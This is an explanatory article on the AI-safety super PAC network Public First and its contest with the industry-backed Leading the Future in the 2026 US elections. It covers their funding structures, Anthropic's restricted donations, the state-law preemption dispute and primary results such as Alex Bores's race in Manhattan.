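# Public First: the AI-safety super PACs and their contest with Leading the Future in the 2026 US elections

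## What are Public First and Leading the Future, and what does each want?

Public First is an American political network that supports candidates who favour stricter safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of the House of Representatives, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched it in November 2025, a year before the midterm elections. They meant it to counter Leading the Future, a larger network that AI investors and executives had started three months earlier to elect candidates friendly to the industry. Each network combines a nonprofit with several super PACs and has separate arms for Democratic and Republican races. Much of their dispute concerns preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides the states' own AI laws.

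### Super PACs, nonprofits and the path of a dollar

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the form grew out of two court rulings of 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions pay for election advertising from their own treasuries. Two months later a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow* that the government may not cap donations to committees that only make independent expenditures. Individuals, companies and unions can therefore give as much as they like. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the few exceptions, among them foreign nationals and federal contractors. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects campaign-finance reports and enforces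 the law.)

An independent expenditure is spending on a message that urges voters to elect or defeat a particular candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign or party. According to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, a message can qualify without the words "vote for" if a reasonable person could only read it as urging a vote for or against a candidate. To judge whether a group has coordinated with a campaign, the FEC looks at who paid, what the advertisement contains and how the payer dealt with the candidate's people. A suggestion from the candidate is enough, even without a formal agreement, and so is a shared contractor who passes on the campaign's plans. But a super PAC may repeat a campaign's message without contacting the campaign, by drawing on public material such as its website or the candidate's speeches.

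The nonprofits in both networks are organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They must work mainly for "social welfare", which can include lobbying. The IRS, the federal tax agency, also lets them do some election work, as long as it is not their primary activity. These groups report their substantial donors to the IRS, but the public generally does not learn the names (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Political spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way is called dark money.

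Suppose someone who wants stricter AI rules gives a million dollars to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of Carson and Stewart's network. The nonprofit can spend the money itself on polling, lobbying or advertisements about AI policy. It can also pass some of it to one of its super PACs, such as Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. The super PAC must report the gift to the FEC, but it lists Public First Action as the donor. If it then buys a television spot for a candidate in a Republican primary, it must report the purchase to the FEC, and the spot must say that Defending Our Values PAC paid for it. A viewer who looks up the super PAC can find the nonprofit behind it but not the original donor, whose name would be public if they had given to the super PAC directly.

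### From Fairshake to two AI networks

The model for using this machinery on behalf of a technology industry came from cryptocurrency. In 2024 crypto companies funded a super PAC called Fairshake. According to *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, by the blogger danieleth, the industry builds a fund large enough to frighten people and spends it for friendly candidates, in either party, and against hostile ones. The advertisements praise or attack a candidate over whatever voters care about most, such as health care or inflation, and do not mention crypto. They are meant to teach sitting politicians that crossing the industry will hurt them politically, whatever their voters think of it, rather than to persuade voters about crypto. This can influence even politicians whose races the fund never enters.

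AI companies had an obvious use for such a fund. In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, a state that regulated AI would lose access to federal funds. The amount was disputed. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the restriction applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, said the wording held $42 billion of broadband grants hostage. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives her side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Cantwell and the Tennessee Republican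 Marsha Blackburn. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote to keep it.

Leading the Future launched eight weeks later, on 25 August, with more than $100 million promised. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the launch release, names the first backers, including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group drew on Fairshake's people as well as its strategy. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman. Chris Lehane, who had helped to launch Fairshake and was by then OpenAI's head of global affairs, discussed the idea for the new group with Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist before it launched.

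In November the White House and its allies tried preemption again. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in WLF 2026). His AI adviser, David Sacks, worked with the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, to put a preemption clause into the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the drive aimed to head off regulation in New York and California. Carson and Stewart announced Public First during this fight, with an initial goal of $50 million.

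On 2 December Scalise gave up, telling reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the sponsors' framing. They proposed to remove state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them, which united child-safety groups, AI-safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against the measure. Public First was too new to have played much part, but Carson was involved as president of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025) reports that he welcomed the result.

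Later that month Trump signed an executive order with the same goal. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes a draft directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attaching conditions to federal grants. Axios noted that such an order has far less force than a statute. Lasting preemption still required an act of Congress, and voters would elect a new Congress in November 2026.

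Just after Public First's launch, danieleth argued that a smaller fund could blunt the effect of a larger one. The first dollars in a primary, which make a candidate's name known, do more than later ones, so a fund half the size has more than half the effect. Polls consistently showed that the public wanted more regulation of AI. When big donors are only on the other side, a politician has to weigh money against voters, but when they are on both sides, the voters' views decide the matter. A public fight between two rich groups also draws attention to AI, which weakens a method that works best when voters are thinking about something else. These were predictions by a sympathetic writer before anyone had voted, but they match how Carson later described the purpose of the money. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), he promised that "no elected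 official will stand alone" after backing AI safeguards, which offered politicians protection against the kind of threat Fairshake's method relies on.

### How the two networks are built

On paper the networks look much alike.

| Role | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Public First Action (Brad Carson and Chris Stewart) | Build American AI (Nathan Leamer) |
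| Super PAC for both parties | Public First PAC | Leading the Future (Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto) |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC (Carson) | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values PAC (Stewart) | American Mission |

Carson and Stewart each run the arm that serves their own party, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's money. They began with the two party committees and the nonprofit, and the bipartisan super PAC came later. Leading the Future also has a leader from each side. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republican campaigns, and Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Separate party arms let a network advertise in a Republican primary under a name that has never helped a Democrat.

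Public First takes in money through its nonprofit, which funds its super PACs, while Leading the Future takes it in through a super PAC, which must name its donors. That super PAC funds the party arms, Think Big and American Mission, and sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It also funds Build American AI, whose other donors remain private. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported when Build American AI started that it would run advertisements about legislation and leave candidates to the super PACs.

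Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs in this way from donors nobody could identify. The practice is common in Washington, but it is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. The industry's network, Leading the Future, has a better record of disclosing its donors, but has faced a complaint about disclosing where its money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had concealed the final recipients of more than 90 per cent of their spending by routing it through newly formed Delaware companies.

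### What each side wants

Leading the Future bases its case on economic growth and competition with China. In the launch release that Georgia CEO reprinted, its founders pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI infrastructure each year and promised "broad economic growth for working people". They said they would oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the politicians who support such policies. Its demand for one national framework follows from these arguments. An AI company offers the same model in every state, so it could face fifty sets of obligations for one product, and a single strict state could in effect set terms for the whole country. Particle News reported that Build American AI spent $10 million on a campaign for a uniform national approach that would override tougher state rules.

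The release was much vaguer about what the national rules should contain. Moffatt and Vlasto named the kinds of policy they would fight, but no duty that a federal law should place on AI developers. Leamer was somewhat more specific during the defence-bill fight, when he endorsed a federal framework that Transformer judged would have looked too expansive six months earlier.

Public First's platform is more specific. Its best-known donor, the AI company Anthropic (2026), lists four priorities:

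- Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models should have to show the public how they manage the risks.
- Congress should pass a robust federal framework, and should leave state laws alone unless it enacts stronger safeguards than theirs.
- The government should control exports of AI chips, so that the United States stays ahead of authoritarian rivals.
- Regulation should deal first with the nearest serious dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

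In public, Carson and Stewart speak in broader terms, often about children and jobs. Anthropic has gone further than the four priorities. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift, for policy work rather than elections, and argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and, if necessary, block the deployment of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

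Both networks say they want federal rules and want America to beat China. Their approaches to beating China are different but compatible. Leading the Future would keep regulation from slowing American companies, while Public First would keep competitors from getting the best chips.

The harder disagreement is over what should happen while Congress has passed nothing. Both preemption attempts of 2025 would have removed state laws first and left a federal standard for later. Public First objects to that order, and it has a point, because AI companies have little reason to accept new federal duties once the state laws are gone. The industry can answer that Congress may take years and that the patchwork of state laws will grow in the meantime. Transformer reports that Public First usually accuses Leading the Future of talking about a federal standard in public while fighting regulation as such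 in private. The 2025 bills give that charge some support, though Leamer's later shift counts against it. Public First faces suspicion too. Citation Needed notes that some critics think Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its business. Anthropic replies that the policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

In June 2026, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act that offered a possible compromise. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would freeze state AI laws for three years and force the most powerful AI developers to open up their models. Such a bill would give each side part of what it asked for and leave them to argue over how much federal regulation should be required in exchange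 for freezing state laws.

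## Who pays for Public First, and what may Anthropic's money be used for?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026 and is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, so the press often described the whole network as Anthropic-backed. But Anthropic's terms bar the use of its money in elections. The network paid for its campaign advertisements mostly with money from donors it does not name, and partly with personal gifts from Anthropic employees and a few outsiders.

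### Two gifts of $20 million

In November 2025, before Anthropic had given the network anything, the New York Times reported that senior employees at the company were discussing how it could spend money on politics, and that its executives would probably donate to Carson's new group. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reported that neither Carson nor a spokesperson would commit to refusing Anthropic's money.

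Anthropic gave the first $20 million on 12 February 2026. It argued that time to get AI policy right was running out and that no federal framework was likely soon. It cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political groups, while few organized efforts supported regulation.

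The fundraising totals Public First claimed rose quickly. Carson told the New York Times in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million. In April he said it had more than $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. On 30 June the group announced a total of more than $80 million, including $20 million raised in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by then, so about $60 million came from other donors if the total is right, which outsiders cannot check. When a reporter asked in April whether Carson's $50 million referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, and how much of it could go to elections, a spokesperson did not answer.

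Anthropic gave its second $20 million on 21 July, which would take the total past $100 million by the group's figures. This time Anthropic based its argument on what its products could do. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company had released it only to selected cyber defenders.

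Anthropic's policy demands had grown too. By July it wanted compulsory testing of models that pose catastrophic risks, independent evaluation of the results and civil penalties for unsafe practices, as well as the power to block dangerous models. None of these had been among its four priorities in February. It also wanted tighter export controls, now covering chipmaking equipment, and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

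### The restriction and the ban on contractors

Most reporters took the February gift to be campaign money. Bloomberg Government did so in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week later, when the network's Democratic super PAC began advertising for a congressional candidate in Manhattan, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described it as "backed by Anthropic". In its announcement, Anthropic had referred to "public education about AI" but had not mentioned any limit on how the group could use the money.

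In April Anthropic told a reporter that it had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, which broke the story, admitted that Transformer, like everyone else, had wrongly assumed the money could be used that way. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the mistake. It probably helped the network, since politicians and other donors could believe that one of the richest AI companies was funding its campaign spending and might add much more.

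Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on federal contractors. That law bars companies with government contracts from contributing to "any political party, committee, or candidate for Federal office". It is meant to keep companies from buying contracts with political donations, or appearing to. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The ban does not stop the company's employees from giving their own money.

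A 501(c)(4) offers a way around the ban, because a super PAC that receives money from a nonprofit reports only the nonprofit's name. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would still break the law if it gave money to a nonprofit and earmarked it for a super PAC. But he said that the FEC ignores such gifts, and that none of his many complaints about indirect gifts had led to enforcement. Even for open violations, fines can be small. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 for donating $300,000 to a super PAC in the 2020 cycle.

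Anthropic could therefore have taken a legal risk with little chance of punishment. Its restriction avoids the problem if Public First Action honours it. In July the company described the terms more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used for races at any level, from Congress down to local office. It did not say whether it had widened the February terms or was only describing them more fully. The contractor ban would not require a limit on state and local races, so Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid association with campaigning in general.

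### How restricted money makes room for election spending

Public First Action may not make election work its primary activity. The usual interpretation is that election work must stay below half of its spending, although Transformer cautions that the real limit could be much lower. Money that cannot go to elections can still allow the group to spend more on them, because it raises the total spending against which the limit is measured.

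The following calculation uses the group's own totals and is not a reported fact about its budget. It assumes that other donors gave $60 million without conditions and that the nonprofit spends everything it has.

| | Without Anthropic | With Anthropic's $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $60 million | $100 million |
| Most it could spend on elections | just under $30 million | just under $50 million |
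| Least it must spend on other work | just over $30 million | just over $50 million |

In the second case, all the election money comes from the other donors. Anthropic's $40 million covers most of the polling, lobbying and public education that the nonprofit needs to do anyway, which frees almost $20 million of the other donors' money for campaigns. Each restricted dollar raises the limit on election spending by fifty cents, as long as the other donors have given enough to reach the higher limit. If Anthropic's $40 million paid for all the nonprofit's non-election work, election spending could reach just under $40 million.

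Public First Action does not seem to have needed the extra room by the autumn. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used FEC filings to add up what the nonprofit had given each of its super PACs: $15.4 million to the Democratic one, $7.9 million to the Republican one and $1 million to the bipartisan one. The total, $24.3 million, is below the $30 million that the example would allow without Anthropic's money. But the IRS test is based on what a group spends, not what it raises. If Public First Action was keeping much of its money in reserve, it would still have had to spend more than $24.3 million on other work, and Anthropic's first gift could have paid for most of that.

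Public First Action had plenty of other work to pay for. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Persuading conservatives to want AI rules is policy education, even if it also helps a Republican candidate who favours them.

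Some advertisements come closer to campaigning. In the spring Public First Action ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". The group asked voters to call Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The IRS does not necessarily count this as political activity, because voters were asked to make a phone call rather than to vote for him. But praise on television can help a politician who is running for election.

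Nobody has reported that Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer advertisement, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's terms would have allowed it. The published terms forbid using the money to "influence" an election, which sounds stricter than the IRS test, so an advertisement could satisfy the IRS and still break them. Only Anthropic and Public First Action know how they apply the word "influence".

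### Who paid for the campaign advertisements

Anthropic's employees could give to Public First PAC even though the company could not. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million in May, and five colleagues gave more than $2 million between them in June. Citation Needed groups these gifts under "Anthropic PBC", but each came from a named employee.

The table adds up the largest individual gifts to the three super PACs through 30 September. The figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and, for the Republican arm, its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

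| Donor | Employer | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California, Berkeley | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |

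Anthropic employees thus supplied nearly $3.4 million that the network could spend on candidates, and most of it went to Democratic races. According to Axios, Public First PAC raised $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That super PAC was then spending heavily in the Manhattan primary.

These gifts are small next to the $24.3 million from Public First Action. The three super PACs had raised a little under $30 million by the end of September, excluding transfers among themselves, and about four-fifths of it came from the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that the super PACs had only about $1.8 million between them on 30 June. The nonprofit was then claiming to have raised more than $80 million, so rivals and voters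 could learn little from the FEC filings about how much the network could still spend.

The size of these transfers also shows that other donors were willing to pay for a good deal of campaigning. That was less clear in April, when the super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending and Transformer suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections.

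### Hidden donors and Anthropic's interests

In April, Transformer criticized the network for hiding the donors behind $5.5 million. By the end of September, that sum had more than quadrupled. Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy was not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley AI policy researcher who openly gave the super PAC $500,000, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard". He gave the money to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

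Cohen is right about Washington practice, but that does not answer the charge of inconsistency. A better defence, which Transformer concedes, is that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help the public judge whether a dangerous technology is under control, while campaign disclosures help voters see who is trying to influence them. A group can care more about the first without being dishonest. Some donors may also not want their employers to know they gave. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). But Woolverton and Markov gave under their own names while working for Anthropic's competitors.

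The secrecy also hurts Public First, because the public cannot verify the restriction on Anthropic's money. The nonprofit says it keeps that money out of politics, and the $60 million it claims to have raised from others would easily cover the $24.3 million it sent to the super PACs. But the public has only the group's word for both statements. A list of the donors behind the transfers would show whether the group followed the restriction.

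The other common criticism is that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future as a very small group that has given more than $180 million to influence rules in which it has a financial stake. Anthropic has promised more scrutiny for companies like itself, and it replied in February that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That limit matters because large companies usually profit from regulation when smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Anthropic's July demands are even harder to explain as self-interest, since a government that could block a dangerous model could block one of Anthropic's.

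Other items on Anthropic's list do serve its interests. Chip controls and measures against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Testing and reporting duties would probably also cost Anthropic less than they would cost a competitor that has done less of this work. None of this makes the policies bad, and the company may sincerely believe in all of them. But the Campaign Legal Center's objection applies whatever Anthropic's motives are, because a company worth close to a trillion dollars can push its views on AI regulation in a way that ordinary voters cannot.

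### Leading the Future's donors and the Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors, and there are very few. By the end of March 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million. According to Transformer's tracker, these four people supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million that the main super PAC had raised. Joe Lonsdale's company gave another $250,000 directly to the Republican arm, and Ron Conway gave $500,000 to the Democratic one.

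The question about government contractors also applies to Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Transformer notes that Perplexity is a government contractor and gave the money through a technically separate company, Perplex AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors, but he gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI maintain that it is staying out of the midterms.

Larger figures for the network are common. Its leaders claimed $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by April, including affiliated groups. Some of this may be pledges or money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI. The Campaign Legal Center's (2026) FEC complaint, filed on 5 May, also gives a total of about $125 million, but it lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz in addition to the $50 million from its two founders. The FEC total was only $75.5 million, so the complaint appears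 to count the same $50 million twice.

The error does not affect the complaint's main argument, which is about where the money went. Think Big, the Democratic arm, had paid 96.8 per cent of its $6.7 million in spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission, the Republican arm, had paid 94.4 per cent of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no websites. The Campaign Legal Center found no clients for them except the two super PACs and a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for almost everything a campaign needs, from polling and television advertisements to text messages.

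A political committee must report whom it pays, but it does not usually have to list its contractors' suppliers. The FEC set out the conditions for omitting them in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The contractor was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the Delaware companies meet none of these conditions and merely pass payments on to the real suppliers. If so, the super PACs should have named those suppliers. Their names matter for enforcing the ban on coordination through shared contractors.

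The evidence is strong but circumstantial. The complaint does not establish who runs the companies or whom they paid. The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they complied with the law (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The FEC's past decisions may also help them. Three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, the renamed committee of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, arguing that a committee must name the final recipient only if the company in between is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center disputes that reading in court, but it also believes these two companies are conduits, so it could win even under the narrower rule.

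The practice continued after the complaint. Payments to new Delaware companies had passed $30 million by late October, according to an analysis in The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

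## How did Public First choose its races, and how did it fare in the primaries?

Public First looked for candidates in both parties who already favoured some AI safeguards, and most of those it backed won their primaries. By 9 July it had lost only one race out of eleven, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, which accounted for more than half of its campaign spending.

### Why Carson thought a smaller fund could win

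Carson argued that his side could win with half of Leading the Future's money because most voters already agreed with it. He liked to ask people whether they would rather be on his side, with "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment", or the industry's, with $100 million and the other 15 per cent. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, which quotes the remark, also cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. The Pew Research Center found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned about the growing use of AI. Stewart told Deseret News (2026) that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and not very partisan, which is why the network thought it could campaign in both parties.

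The polls support Carson on what voters want, but they also show that voters care more about many other issues. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. A voter can want AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rents or immigration. A politician who ignores the majority on AI therefore risks little, while one who angers the industry may face millions of dollars in attack ads.

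Carson meant to reduce that second risk by promising that no official who backed safeguards would stand alone. To make the promise believable, the network had to spend heavily on candidates the industry attacked, even those who might lose.

### Choosing candidates and writing advertisements

The stated standard for support was undemanding. In January 2026 Carson said that he and Stewart would support candidates who opposed selling America's best chips to China and wanted "reasonable guardrails around AI", according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). In February the group announced a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* lists its topics, including transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection and the balance between federal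 and state rules. Stewart said his super PAC also interviewed candidates before backing them.

In February the network expected to support 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal elections, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, which preserves part of a CNBC report. By July Carson was planning for 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, he told CNBC, though the group had entered only eleven.

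Public First launched its first two campaigns on 12 February, both about technology policy. Public First Action praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a candidate for governor of Tennessee, for her work on the Kids Online Safety Act. It also promoted her TRUMP America AI Act, which would write the president's call for a national AI framework into law. That bill was an odd choice for a group that defends state AI laws, although Blackburn had also co-sponsored the amendment that struck the moratorium in 2025. In Nebraska, Defending Our Values PAC praised Senator Pete Ricketts for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Axios reported that the PAC had spent roughly $250,000 on him by the end of March.

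Later advertisements mostly left AI out. One for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, an article for the Los Angeles Times, found that both networks largely avoided the subject. In North Carolina, Public First's advertisements presented Representative Valerie Foushee as an opponent of Trump and of ICE, the federal immigration police. Leaving out the sponsor's own issue was Fairshake's method, and it suits an issue that voters rank 29th. But the advertisements did little to make AI a normal campaign topic, one of the questionnaire's stated aims.

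### The main primary races

The sums below come from Citation Needed, which compiles them from FEC records.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Spent in support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York, 12th District | $13.2 million | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina, 4th District | $1.6 million | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th District | $1.5 million | Won after a runoff |
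| Celeste Maloy | Republican | Utah, 3rd District | $998,700 | Won |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd District | $959,900 | Unconfirmed |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th District | $857,400 | Unconfirmed |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,300 | Unconfirmed |

CNBC reported on 9 July that every candidate Public First had supported, except Bores, had won, which implies that De La Cruz and Maloy won. CNBC counted eleven races without listing them, while Citation Needed lists fourteen, so CNBC's count may not include Marques, Singer or Hern. In Florida, the network also spent $740,300 against Singer's rival Daniel Franzese.

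Foushee had the most direct influence on AI policy, as one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, a post she took in December 2025. Maloy told a debate audience that she had "worked hard" against the White House's attempts to stop states from regulating AI, Deseret News reported. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, argued that government rules would destroy the free market in AI, so Utah Republicans had a choice on the issue.

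The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that De La Cruz supported AI and cryptocurrency development on his campaign website, but also stronger chip export controls and better security at AI laboratories. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on him before the March primary and about $1 million more by early June, after the race went to a runoff. Citation Needed lists the spending on Marques, Singer and Hern but doesn't report any position on AI for them.

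Another Texan, the Democrat Colin Allred, came closest to the network's platform. He wanted export controls on chips and a federal AI framework that left state laws in place. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent close to $150,000 on him by mid-March. His website had a chatbot, run on Anthropic's model Claude, that answered voters' questions as his six-month-old puppy. His opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, said the chatbot was spreading misinformation about Allred's record.

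By 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had also won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, the Illinois Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, also lost. Both groups' records partly reflect their choice of candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway.

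The two networks also mostly kept out of each other's races, except in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores there.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's 12th District covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, so the primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had been an engineer at the data company Palantir and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement.

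Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI. It applies only to the largest developers. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* sets out what they must do:

- Each year they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks.
- They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them.
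- If they fail to report or make false statements, the state attorney general can sue them.

The original bill set fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken it, and they cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and relaxed the reporting requirements.

Leading the Future accepted the weaker law but still opposed Bores, its author. It had announced in November, before Hochul signed the bill, that it would campaign against him, and it pledged $10 million to defeat him. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the industry wanted to show members of Congress that regulating it would end their careers. Bores used the attacks in his own campaign, telling voters that AI's richest donors were afraid of him.

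The attack advertisements did not argue against AI regulation. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some criticized Bores's past at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a Leading the Future donor. Others brought up the convicted crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. One included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", which would make little sense to voters who did not want AI safety.

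Public First entered the race in February with $450,000 for Bores, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him. Public First's advertisements in this race did talk about AI. One said that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act to hold large technology companies accountable.

In March each network had a poll that supported its account of the race. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20 per cent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future's poll put Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, first with 23 per cent and Bores on 11 per cent. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported a third poll, for the campaign of the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway, that also had Schlossberg ahead and Bores on 11 per cent. Prediction markets, where people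 bet on the outcome, strongly favoured Lasher, who had 6 per cent in Leading the Future's poll.

### How much Public First spent on Bores

Press figures for the network's spending on Bores vary widely, mostly because the money came late. Wieder put the total at more than $7.5 million in June, and The New Republic put it at $10 million just before the vote. After the result, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported roughly $13 million, consistent with Citation Needed's $13.2 million.

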